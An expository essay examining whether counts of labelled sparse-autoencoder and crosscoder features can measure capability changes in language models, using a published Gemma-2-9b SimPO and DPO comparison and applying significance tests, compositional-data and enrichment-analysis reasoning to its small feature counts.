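# Can counts of labelled features measure how much a language model's capability changed?

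## What is being counted: dictionaries, features, labels and categories

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which carry what it has computed about the text so far. Interpretability researchers study activations to learn how models work. Model diffing, a branch of interpretability, compares the insides of two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is additional training that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant or adjusts an existing assistant.

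Some model-diffing studies report their results as counts. The researchers break both models' activations down into units called features, have another language model write a short label for each feature, sort the labels into categories such as "safety" or "code", and compare the size of each category between the models. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) did this for two versions of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. They reported that an extra round of training on human preferences had enhanced the model's safety mechanisms (+32.8 percent) and weakened technical capabilities such as code and mathematics (−17.4 percent).

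A large collection of features might reveal a change that nobody was looking for, whereas a benchmark measures only what its makers thought to test. But those percentages describe features, which are odd things to count. A feature comes out of a training run with settings that somebody chose, and a language model names it from a small sample of text.

### From activations to features

Counting the raw numbers would be simpler, but they are hard to interpret. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of them take high values in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has numbers per token by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap is tolerable because any one token involves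 only a few concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lightly simplified, an encoder first computes a code z, with one number per feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

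W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b and b_enc are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = Σ z_i d_i + b

Here d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i is its activation on the current token. Many papers call the features "latents".

Suppose feature 4,017 in a dictionary is active when a text is about opening a lock without the key. In "how do I open a padlock if I lost the key", z_4017 is 6 on the word "padlock". The reconstruction x̂ then includes six times the direction d_4017, plus contributions from a few dozen other features, such as those for the question form and the everyday tone. On a pancake recipe, z_4017 is zero.

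Training has to balance accurate reconstruction against sparsity, meaning that only a few features are active on any token. The training loss includes the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² to keep the reconstruction close to the original. Without sparsity, the network could spread every activation over the whole dictionary, and no feature would need to represent anything specific.

The older way to enforce sparsity adds an L1 penalty, λ Σ z_i, to the loss, so each active feature raises the loss in proportion to its activation. Gao and colleagues point out that this penalty pushes all activations toward zero, including those that should be large. Their TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations on each token, setting the rest to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to the whole batch instead of to each token. For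 a batch of n tokens, the method keeps the n × k largest activations, so a token with little content may use a single feature and another more than eighty. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a feature's activation no longer depends on which other texts are in the batch.

The loss has no term for meaning, so feature 4,017 exists because using its slot for a lock direction lowers the reconstruction error more than some other use would. The researcher chooses the number of slots. Bussmann and colleagues trained dictionaries with as few as 3,072 features, while Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million on activations of GPT-4. Not every slot is used. Gao and colleagues cite an earlier dictionary in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive, and they reduced the dead fraction in their own largest dictionary to 7 percent.

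Many people who count features use autoencoders that others trained, and so inherit their settings. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), for instance, provides autoencoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Two models, one dictionary

An ordinary autoencoder describes one model. If a researcher trains separate autoencoders on two models, feature 4,017 in one dictionary need not correspond to feature 4,017 in the other.

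One remedy is to run both models through the same autoencoder. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) does this for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset. The changes were mostly in a small subset of features. Setting those features to zero quickly ruined the model's performance on mathematics, while setting random features to zero did little harm. This method works well for a concept that both models have and one uses more, but less well for a concept that fine-tuning created, because a dictionary made for the original model may have no direction for it.

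The crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, learns one dictionary from both models at once. The researcher feeds the same text to models A and B. The encoder reads both sets of activations and produces a single code z, and the decoder has a separate direction for each model, as in the equations of Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*:

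x̂^A = Σ z_i d_i^A + b^A

x̂^B = Σ z_i d_i^B + b^B

Feature 4,017 now has one activation on the word "padlock" but two directions, whose lengths can differ. If d_4017^A has a length near zero and d_4017^B does not, the feature helps to reconstruct only model B. Researchers then call it model-specific and infer that model A lacks it.

The number of model-specific features a crosscoder finds depends partly on the design of its loss. In the L1 crosscoder, the penalty on feature i is z_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖), its activation times the summed lengths of its directions in the two models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain that adding the two lengths separately encourages model-specific features, and that a single length computed over both directions together does not produce them. But when dictionary slots are scarce, training favours shared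 features, because each one reduces the error in both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, counter this by reserving part of the dictionary for each model, 5 percent in one of their comparisons. They therefore choose the number of reserved features rather than discover it.

Model-specific features are a small minority in an ordinary crosscoder. Lindsey and colleagues trained one with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found four to five thousand specific to each, about half a percent of the total for each model. They could not readily interpret most of these features.

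### From features to labels

At this point feature 4,017 is a number and a pair of directions. A person or an automated system has to read the texts and supply the label "lock", which appears nowhere in the dictionary.

Paulo and colleagues built the pipeline that many later studies follow. They run the model under study over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they collect 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the tokens on which the feature is active, and ask a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) to write a label describing what the excerpts have in common. To check the label, they give it to a language model along with new excerpts and ask which of them activate the feature. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

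Boughorbel and colleagues use a similar procedure with Claude 3 Opus. They show it the documents that activate a feature most strongly and ask for the common pattern, a name of one to five words, a description of two or three sentences, and a confidence rating with reasons.

A feature's label depends on which excerpts are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples are concise and specific but miss much of what activates the feature, while samples spread evenly over all levels of activation can yield labels too broad to be useful. The strongest excerpts for feature 4,017 might all concern padlocks, and the label would be "lock picking". Weaker excerpts might include a forgotten phone passcode and a jammed car door, and the label could become "gaining access to closed things". Both labels are defensible, but only "lock picking" sounds like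 a safety matter.

### From labels to categories

In most studies, a language model also does the final sorting, but the categories differ considerably. Boughorbel and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus group similar descriptions into 30 categories, which they then grouped into seven classes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the model seven predefined categories, including Persona, Structure and Code, and has it assign exactly one to each feature. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) divides safety alone into eight categories. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses a dictionary of 131,072 features and only a "yes" or "no" label for whether a feature is safety-related.

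Feature 4,017 could be classified differently under each scheme. In the eight-way safety list, it would probably go under dangerous or illegal suggestions. In the scheme of Boughorbel and colleagues, it could go under "Harmful Content Detection", which covers requests about illegal activities, or under "Educational Explanation" if most of the excerpts are patient tutorials. With a yes-or-no question, the answer might depend on the label's wording. Features like this need a tie-breaking rule. The rule in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) is to choose the dominant category, and to write "Uncategorized" if the evidence supports no single reading. In that study, people make the final decision and GPT-4o only makes suggestions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorts features into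 five linguistic types and two annotators check a sample. The annotators reclassified 11 percent of the features that GPT-4 had called semantic.

### From categories to a number

After the sorting, the arithmetic is short. Let n_c be the number of features in category c, and N the number of all features sorted for that model. The share of the category is

s_c = n_c / N

and if s_c' is the share in the second model, the relative change is

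(s_c' − s_c) / s_c

*Beyond the Leaderboard* reports relative changes. Its safety class rises from 16.07 to 21.35 percent of the sorted features. Dividing that increase of 5.28 percentage points by the starting share gives the reported 32.8 percent.

N can differ between the two models, so a category's share can change even when its count does not. Suppose a researcher sorts 100 model-specific features for model A and 80 for model B, and each model has 12 in the safety category. The safety share rises from 12 to 15 percent, a relative change of +25 percent. If the researcher then rereads the excerpts for feature 4,017, one of model B's twelve, and moves it to "household repairs", model B's safety share falls to 11/80, or 13.75 percent, and the relative change drops to about +15 percent. Shares also have to add up to 100 percent, so when one category's share grows, another's must shrink, even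 if the number of features in that other category stayed the same.

The count n_c does not include the activations z_i, so a feature that is strongly active on one token in a hundred adds as much to n_c as one that is weakly active on one token in a million.

### The inference and its premises

Readers conclude from such a table that model B has more or less of some capability than model A. Drawing that conclusion from a difference in counts or shares requires the following assumptions.

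1. The difference exceeds chance. With a dozen features in a category, a gap of two or three could be luck.
2. The features counted belong to one model only. If model A also represents lock picking and the crosscoder missed it, fine-tuning did not add the feature. Minder and colleagues found that L1 crosscoders make this mistake often.
3. Each feature is one unit. A dictionary might hold "padlocks", "car doors" and "safes" where another holds a single lock feature, and three would then count for one.
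4. The count does not depend on how the dictionary was trained. Yet even runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting point, learn partly different features, as Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, confirm.
5. The labels are right. "Lock picking" has to describe what activates feature 4,017 in general, beyond the excerpts that the labelling model saw.
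6. The categories are apt. They have to group features by the capability in question, and a feature about locks has to land where a reader of the table would expect it.
7. More features in a category mean more of the capability. A model with ten features for lock picking would have to be better at something than a model with two.

"Capability" covers what a model can do when it tries, while most safety claims concern propensity, which is what it tends to do. Feature 4,017 could be active both in a model that explains how to open the padlock and in one that refuses.

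The conclusion needs all seven premises to be true. A large, repeatable difference between well-labelled features is not evidence of a change in ability if the number of features does not track ability. Even if it does, a count that came from the training settings would not measure that change. The premises are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities does not give the right odds. But as a rough guide, if each had a 90 percent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all seven being true would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent.

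## One published case: Gemma-2-9b after preference training

Boughorbel and colleagues reported a 32.8 percent gain in safety, based on 18 features in one model and 19 in the other. They did not print those counts, but they can be calculated from the shares in their tables, which are given to two decimal places. Their study, presented in November 2025 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, covers the whole process from training crosscoders to making claims about what a model gained and lost.

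### A popular model and a doubt about it

Google released Gemma-2-9b as a base model, which only continues text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which answers like an assistant. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained the instruction-tuned model further on preferences. They had Gemma write up to five answers to each prompt, and a reward model (a network that scores answers as a stand-in for human judges) picked out better and worse ones. For a prompt x with a better answer y_w and a worse answer y_l, the SimPO loss is

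L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to an answer, |y| is the answer's length in tokens, σ is the logistic function, and β and γ are constants. The loss shrinks as the better answer becomes more probable per token than the worse one, by a margin that γ sets. Without the division by length, training overcompensates for the low total probability of long answers and produces long, poor text. An older method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does not divide by length. It compares how far each answer's probability has moved from its value in the original model. Meng and colleagues also trained a DPO version of Gemma.

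The SimPO training took only about 100 minutes on eight H100 processors, according to Meng, Xia and Chen's *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, but it made Gemma's answers much more popular. Gemma's length-adjusted win rate rose from 51.1 to 72.4 percent on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's own. On Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, Gemma rose from 36th to 25th place and ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

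Boughorbel and colleagues asked whether SimPO had made the model more capable or only more appealing. The question was reasonable because every training answer came from Gemma itself, so the training mostly taught the model which of its own answers a judge would like. Chatbot Arena voters also reward length and formatting. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for answer length, headers, bold text and lists to the regression that produces the site's scores. This "style control" changed the ranking noticeably, and length had the strongest effect of the four. On AlpacaEval 2, the SimPO model's answers were about 17 percent longer than the original model's.

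### A direct comparison that found nothing

To look inside the models, Boughorbel and colleagues trained BatchTopK crosscoders on layer 20. Each had 114,688 features, with an average of 100 active per token, and learned from 200 million tokens of web pages and chatbot conversations. The first crosscoder compared the instruction-tuned model (A) with the SimPO model (B). For each feature, they computed

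Δ = ½ ( (‖d^B‖ − ‖d^A‖) / max(‖d^A‖, ‖d^B‖) + 1 )

A value of 0 means that only the instruction-tuned model has the feature, 1 means that only the SimPO model has it, and 0.5 means that the feature's direction is equally long in both. All features fell between 0.1 and 0.9, and most between 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.3, the SimPO model's direction is still 60 percent as long as the instruction-tuned model's, so the feature helps reconstruct both models' activations.

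The researchers' explanation was that SimPO adjusts surface preferences within a narrow range of behaviour, without adding fundamentally new representations. This partly answers their question, and suggests a change in style rather than ability. But the differences were too subtle to interpret, so they instead trained one crosscoder on the base and instruction-tuned models, and another on the base and SimPO models. They also applied Latent Scaling, a check that Minder and colleagues developed to catch features that a crosscoder wrongly assigns to one model. This left 113 features in the instruction-tuned model and 92 in the SimPO model that were absent from the base model. Each set is about a thousandth of its dictionary.

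In the new design, the instruction-tuned model's 113 features and the SimPO model's 92 come from separate dictionaries, and the study did not match features between them. Since SimPO training started from the instruction-tuned model, many of the 92 probably have a counterpart among the 113. Comparing the two lists can show that the features the base model lacks are spread differently across topics in each case, but it cannot show that SimPO created any particular feature. The one crosscoder that could have shown this revealed no such feature.

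### The published claims

Boughorbel and colleagues then named and sorted the features. They first tried standard linguistic categories, such as morphology and syntax, but found them too narrow for functions like content moderation. They instead used the 30 categories and seven classes that Claude 3 Opus helped to build, and compared each category's share between the models.

They report that SimPO strengthened safety (+32.8 percent), linguistic capabilities (+43.8 percent) and instruction following (+151.7 percent), and weakened hallucination detection (−68.5 percent) and the model's references to itself (−44.1 percent). They interpret this as a shift from introspection and fact-checking towards fluent, confident answers, which might explain why people liked the model more. However, "factual verification", which overlaps with hallucination detection, rose by 88.8 percent.

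These headline figures mix two levels of the scheme. Safety and linguistic capabilities are whole classes, while instruction following, hallucination detection and self-reference are single categories. Instruction following belongs to the class "User Interaction Management", whose share fell by 13.5 percent. A reader who saw only the class figures would conclude that SimPO made the model worse at dealing with users.

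The same procedure gave a different profile for the DPO model. Error handling rose by 32 percent, user interaction by 28 percent and formatting by 20 percent, while safety fell by 9 percent and linguistic capabilities by 12 percent. Boughorbel and colleagues concluded that DPO improves style and helpfulness but somewhat reduces safety, and they took the difference between the two profiles as evidence that their method applies beyond SimPO.

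### The counts behind the percentages

The smallest share in the SimPO results is 1.12 percent, for hallucination detection. If that is one feature, the total must be 89, because 1/88 is 1.14 percent and 1/90 is 1.11 percent. If it were two features, the total would be about 179, far more than the 92 the researchers started with. All the other SimPO shares are also whole numbers divided by 89. The same reasoning gives a total of 112 for the instruction-tuned model and 109 for the DPO model. The shares therefore leave out one of the 113 features and three of the 92, perhaps because those features had no clear label.

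The counts in this table are arithmetic on the published shares. The changes are the published ones, relative to the instruction-tuned model.

| Class | Instruction-tuned | SimPO | Change in share | DPO | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic capabilities | 7 | 8 | +43.8% | 6 | −12% |
| Safety and content moderation | 18 | 19 | +32.8% | 16 | −9% |
| Information processing | 19 | 16 | +6.0% | 16 | −13% |
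| Format and structure control | 12 | 10 | +4.9% | 14 | +20% |
| User interaction management | 16 | 11 | −13.5% | 20 | +28% |
| Specialised capabilities | 32 | 21 | −17.4% | 28 | −10% |
| Error handling and quality control | 7 | 4 | −28.1% | 9 | +32% |
| Sum of the classes | 111 | 89 | | 109 | |

The instruction-tuned column adds up to 111 instead of 112, so one feature has no class.

Most of the safety gain comes from the denominator. Because the total fell from 112 to 89, a class with exactly as many features in both models would show an increase of 112/89 − 1, or 25.8 percent. For safety, the calculation is

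(19/18) × (112/89) = 1.056 × 1.258 = 1.328

The one additional safety feature accounts for a factor of 1.056 and the smaller total for a factor of 1.258. If the SimPO crosscoder had yielded a total of 109 features, as the DPO one did, the same 19 safety features would have meant a gain of 8.5 percent. Information processing and formatting both lost features, but their shares rose. Only two of the seven classes gained features after SimPO, one each.

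Dividing by the total makes sense if the crosscoder happened to find fewer features of every kind, because comparing shares corrects for that and comparing raw counts would mislead. But if SimPO really left the model with fewer features that the base model lacks, comparing shares makes a general loss look like a gain in safety. The right choice depends on why the total fell by 23, which Boughorbel and colleagues did not investigate.

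The counts for single categories are even smaller. Instruction following went from two features to four, and the +151.7 percent is based entirely on that change. Template following has the same numbers. Hallucination detection went from four to one, factual verification from two to three, and multilingual processing from four to five. Within the safety class, sexual content filtering rose from five to seven, while the other five categories, which include refusals and jailbreak detection, together went from 13 to 12. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

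The specialised class had the largest absolute change, a loss of eleven features. Eight of the eleven came from two categories: self-reference fell from nine features to four, and code generation from seven to four. Boughorbel and colleagues present the class's 17.4 percent decrease under the heading of code generation and mathematics, but none of their 30 categories is about mathematics, and the class also contains creative writing, role-play, business communication and explanations for beginners.

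The contrast between SimPO and DPO depends on similarly small numbers. The safety comparison is 19 features against 16. DPO's loss of linguistic capabilities is a change of one feature, and its 32 percent gain in error handling is a change of two.

### How the counts compare with behaviour

The study includes one set of behavioural data, the LMArena scores of both models as of 18 September 2025. The scores are on the Elo scale, on which a model with a 20-point lead wins about 53 percent of votes. The table pairs the scores with the nearest feature category, where there is one.

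| LMArena category | Nearest feature category | Features | Change in share | Change in Elo | With style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Code generation | 7 → 4 | −28.1% | +19 | +6 |
| Math | none | | | +10 | −12 |
| Instruction following | Instruction following | 2 → 4 | +151.7% | +12 | +8 |
| Chinese | Multilingual processing | 4 → 5 | +57.3% | +40 | +27 |
| German | Multilingual processing | 4 → 5 | +57.3% | +34 | +27 |
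| Russian | Multilingual processing | 4 → 5 | +57.3% | +25 | +15 |
| Overall | | | | +20 | +15 |

Boughorbel and colleagues write that the decline in code and mathematics "is reflected in the LMArena score". But the mathematics score fell only with style control, and the coding score rose with or without it. Because shares are relative, a more generous reading is that these skills gained less than the model as a whole, which is true of both. On that reading, instruction following, which had the largest percentage in the study, should have gained more than average, but it gained less.

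The features matched the score changes best for languages. Chinese and German had the largest gains, though Russian was only average once the scores were controlled for style. Boughorbel and colleagues also note that the Japanese and Korean scores fell, which the features did not reflect. They suggest that the crosscoder's training data may have lacked text in those languages.

The Elo scores are also an unstable measure. In a shorter draft of the paper, without the DPO comparison, Boughorbel and colleagues printed a different LMArena table, in which mathematics and coding both rose by 11 points after style control. In the longer version, the change for mathematics is −12, but the feature percentages and the sentence about the LMArena score are the same in both. Style control also has a weakness, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their analysis is observational, and an answer may be longer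 because it works through the problem, in which case correcting for length removes some of the substance.

Benchmarks with fixed answers don't depend on voters' taste. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Meng and colleagues measured 87.4 percent for the instruction-tuned model, 88.0 for SimPO and 88.5 for DPO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the scores were 72.7, 72.2 and 72.2, in the same order. Neither method noticeably changed Gemma's mathematics or knowledge. But preference training can damage these abilities. When Meng and colleagues applied SimPO to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the version they released scored 57.4 percent on GSM8K, down from 78.5, and 54.9 on MMLU, down from 61.7. That pair of models would be a better test of feature counts, because one is known to have lost capability.

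The claim that SimPO enhanced safety mechanisms is based entirely on the features. LMArena's categories do not cover safety, and Boughorbel and colleagues did not test how often either model refuses harmful requests, gives in to jailbreaks or turns down harmless questions.

They did not measure hallucination either. Some outside evidence on DPO points the other way from the 32 percent rise in error handling. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that standard DPO raised the hallucination rate of Gemma-2-9B from 7.2 to 9.2 percent. That was a separate training run, so the result does not refute the feature count for Meng and colleagues' DPO model. But it does make it risky to infer from two more features in an error-handling class that the model became more reliable.

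The SimPO and DPO models also behave much alike on the available tests. They scored 59.1 and 58.9 percent on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Their GSM8K scores were within half a point of each other, and their MMLU scores were level. But their feature profiles move in opposite directions in five of the seven classes. Boughorbel and colleagues take such differences as a sign that features can be used to detect changes that benchmarks miss. The differences could equally be noise in the counts, and only a behavioural test aimed at one of them could show which explanation is right.

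### The case for the method

Boughorbel and colleagues reasonably criticise the alternatives to counting features. Benchmark questions leak into training data, developers can tune their models to a benchmark, and each benchmark covers only a small part of what a model does. Human votes cover more but are expensive to collect and are influenced by style. The researchers also tried probes, small classifiers that look for a chosen property in a model's activations, on models of about one billion parameters with around 100 datasets. Even these small models did so well on many of the tasks that the probes seemed unlikely to distinguish two similar models. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what a probe should look for.

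A crosscoder does not need a test suite or a guess about what changed. Boughorbel and colleagues go further and say that the shifts they found are visible only through model diffing. That claim is hard to reconcile with their use of LMArena as support, because scores cannot confirm a shift that does not appear in them. Such a shift needs another check, such as intervening on a feature in the running model to see whether the behaviour changes. The researchers mention that crosscoder features allow this, but they report no such experiment.

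The paper's limitations section states that the patterns in two model pairs may not carry over to other models or training methods, and that the analysis cannot definitively establish that the feature differences cause any particular difference in performance. The abstract nevertheless makes a causal claim, describing the method as "attributing performance gaps to concrete mechanistic capabilities".

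The study is more useful as a source of hypotheses. The drop in self-reference features from nine to four suggests that the SimPO model talks less about being an AI. Few people would have thought to check that, and it would be easy to test by giving both models the same few hundred prompts and counting how often each mentions being an AI. Boughorbel and colleagues released their crosscoders and data, so other researchers can read the texts that activate each feature and judge the labels for themselves.

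## Whether the differences exceed chance

The 32.8 percent safety gain in the SimPO study is the relative increase from 18 of 112 features to 19 of 89. Boughorbel and colleagues report no significance tests, error bars or repeat runs, but the counts behind their tables are enough for the standard calculations. These treat each feature as an independent draw, like a voter in a poll. Features don't really meet this assumption, for reasons given below, but the calculations are a useful starting point.

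### The margin of error

The ratio of the two safety shares is 0.2135/0.1607, or 1.328. Ratios have a lopsided distribution, so statisticians work out the margin of error for the logarithm and then convert back:

ln(1.328) = 0.284

standard error = √(1/18 − 1/112 + 1/19 − 1/89) = 0.297

95% interval = exp(0.284 ± 1.96 × 0.297) = 0.74 to 2.38

The counts are therefore compatible with anything from a 26 percent fall in the safety share to a 138 percent rise. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/18 and 1/19, so a larger dictionary would help only if it yielded more safety features.

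This approximation breaks down when a category has only a handful of features. Fisher's exact test avoids it by counting possibilities. Instruction following has six features in all, two in the instruction-tuned model and four in the SimPO model. Suppose somebody shuffled all 201 features and dealt 112 to one model and 89 to the other. The probability that x of the six would land with SimPO is

P(x) = C(89, x) × C(112, 6 − x) / C(201, 6)

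where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For x = 4 this gives 0.179. The p-value adds up the probabilities of every split that is no more likely than the observed one, here x = 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6, and comes to 0.41. So a random deal would produce a split at least this unusual 41 percent of the time, and this is the split that Boughorbel and colleagues report as +151.7 percent. For hallucination detection, which went from four features to one (−68.5 percent), the p-value is 0.39.

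A chi-square test compares the two models across all seven classes at once. For each cell of the table, it takes the observed count O and the count E expected if both models had the same profile, then adds up (O − E)²/E. The instruction-tuned model has 111 of the 200 features with a class, so its expected share of the 37 safety features is 37 × 111/200, or 20.5. The observed count is 18, and the SimPO model has 19 against an expected 16.5. These two cells contribute 0.70 to the table's total of 2.17. With six degrees of freedom (the number of classes minus one), chance alone would produce an average total of 6. The p-value is 0.90.

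The DPO model's profile is even closer to that of the instruction-tuned model, with a chi-square of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.96. Comparing SimPO with DPO gives a chi-square of 4.8 and a p-value of 0.57. Two random draws from a single pool of features would often differ by more than the SimPO and DPO profiles do, yet Boughorbel and colleagues treat the contrast between those profiles as support for their method.

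A chi-square of 2.17 is somewhat low, since chance would give a value that small only about one time in ten. This may be because the two lists share many features. If the researchers had matched the lists, they could have compared only the features that appear in one list, which would be a more sensitive test.

### What the sample could have detected

None of these results shows that SimPO left safety unchanged. Suppose the true shares really were 16.07 and 21.35 percent. With 112 and 89 features, a test at the usual 5 percent level would detect the difference only about 16 percent of the time. Researchers normally aim for 80 percent, and the number of features per model needed for that is

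n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 sets the 5 percent level and 0.84 sets the 80 percent detection rate. The result is about 855 features per model, roughly eight or nine times as many as the crosscoders found.

A small sample also distorts the results that do reach significance. With 18 safety features out of 112 in the instruction-tuned model, the SimPO model would need at least 25 out of 89, a 75 percent rise in the share, for the difference to be significant in an ordinary test of two proportions. If the true gain were a third, every study of this size that found a significant gain would overstate it by a factor of two or more.

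### Thirty categories at once

A researcher who compares 30 categories has 30 chances to mistake random variation for a real difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a well-known 2009 demonstration of this problem, in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Some spots in the salmon's brain seemed to respond, because the standard analysis tested many spots without correcting for their number. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Some of the model's activations still have a statistically significant correlation with whether a film review is positive.

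If there were no real differences, 30 independent tests at the 5 percent level would produce 1.5 false alarms on average, and the probability of at least one would be 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 percent. Exact tests on very small counts produce somewhat fewer. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/30, or 0.0017. Yang, Li and Bickel (2018), in *Empirical Bayes estimation of posterior probabilities of enrichment*, consider this too strict because it misses many real effects. Most researchers in their field, genetics, instead control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of false alarms among reported results.

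The choice of correction makes no difference for SimPO. Of the ten categories with published shares, sexual content filtering has the smallest exact p-value, 0.38, for its rise from five features to seven, which is not significant even without correction. With totals of 112 and 89 features, a category would have to go from no features to eight to pass the Bonferroni threshold, but the average category has fewer than four. Spreading about a hundred features over 30 categories makes it almost impossible to establish a change in any one of them.

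Every feature compared counts as a test, even if only the ten largest changes are printed. In *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024) found that popular genetics software undercounts tests in a similar way, by leaving out categories where it found no matches. Those categories were tested too, and leaving them out makes the remaining results seem more reliable than they are.

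### When the total changes

The number of information processing features fell by 16 percent, from 19 to 16, but their share of the total rose by 6.0 percent because the total fell by 21 percent. More features would not resolve this conflict between the count and the share.

*A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) describes the same difficulty in studies of gut bacteria. The total number of DNA fragments a machine reads from a sample depends mostly on technical factors, so researchers can learn nothing about the bacteria from it. The total number of model-specific features could be similarly arbitrary, because it depends on the researcher's thresholds for calling a feature model-specific.

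Shares also depend on which categories are included. If Boughorbel and colleagues had left out the specialised class, the safety share would have risen from 18/80 to 19/68, a gain of 24 percent instead of 33, even though the safety features were the same.

The statistician John Aitchison developed compositional data analysis in the 1980s for data of this kind. His method replaces shares with the logarithms of ratios between categories. *An Explicit Link between Extreme Value Theory and Compositional Data Analysis* (2026) gives the basic form for categories i and j:

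LR(i, j) = ln(x_i / x_j)

Here x_i and x_j can be counts or shares, since the total cancels out. Adding or removing other categories doesn't change the log-ratio either. The +6.0 percent for information processing means little, because whether the category grew depends on what it is compared with. Its ratio to the specialised class rose 28 percent, from 19/32 to 16/21, but its ratio to safety fell 20 percent, from 19/18 to 16/19.

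The centred log-ratio divides each count by the geometric mean of all the counts, which avoids having to choose a single comparison category. On this measure, information processing rose by about 5 percent and safety by 31 percent, close to the published changes in share. These figures are also relative, so they cannot show whether SimPO added safety features or removed others. Log-ratios also fail when a count is zero, because zero has no logarithm. Hallucination detection fell to one feature in the SimPO model, and if Claude had sorted that feature elsewhere, the category would have no log-ratio unless a researcher replaced the zero with a small number.

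Not all statisticians think shares need this treatment. Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, argue that plain shares are valid, and easier to interpret, when the categories cover everything and the total is meaningful. Their main example is the 24-hour day, in which an extra hour of sleep leaves one hour less for other activities, so the trade-off between the shares is real.

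The seven classes cover nearly all the model-specific features, so the shares describe the two lists fairly. But the comparison with a day is weak, because a model can gain a safety feature without losing one for code. Greenacre and Erb's other example, the stomach contents of fish, is closer to feature counts. The total varies from fish to fish, and they suggest that it may belong in the analysis as a separate variable. For feature counts, that would mean at least printing the totals, 112 and 89, next to the percentages.

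### The missing background

Geneticists have worked on a very similar problem since the late 1990s. An experiment gives them a list of genes whose activity changed, a database sorts genes into functional categories, and they want to know which categories are unusually common on the list. The usual method is over-representation analysis. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG*, give the formula:

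p = Σ C(n, i) × C(N − n, K − i) / C(N, K), summed from i = k to the smaller of K and n

Applied to features, the symbols mean the following:

- N is the number of features in the dictionary that could have ended up on the list. Geneticists call this the background.
- K is the number of those N features that belong to the category.
- n is the number of features on the list.
- k is the number of features on the list that belong to the category.

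The sum is the probability that a list of n features drawn at random from the dictionary would contain k or more from the category. For safety in the SimPO model, k is 19, n is 92 and N is at most 114,688. K is unknown because Boughorbel and colleagues labelled only the model-specific features, so we can't tell whether 19 is more than chance would produce.

Suppose the dictionary had 100,000 working features and 10,000 of them concerned safety. A random list of 92 would contain about nine safety features, and the probability of 19 or more would be about 0.002. Finding 19 would therefore be good evidence that the features missing from the base model are unusually often about safety. But suppose half of the working features had no clear label, and the researcher dropped them from the background, along with the three unlabelled features on the list. The safety share of the background would double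 to 20 percent, and a random list of 89 would contain about 18 safety features. The probability of 19 or more would be 0.42, so finding 19 would no longer be good evidence.

Ziemann and colleagues report that some genetics software makes this mistake. In one of their datasets, the number of significant categories in a large gene database rose from 8 to 54 when they put the unlabelled genes back.

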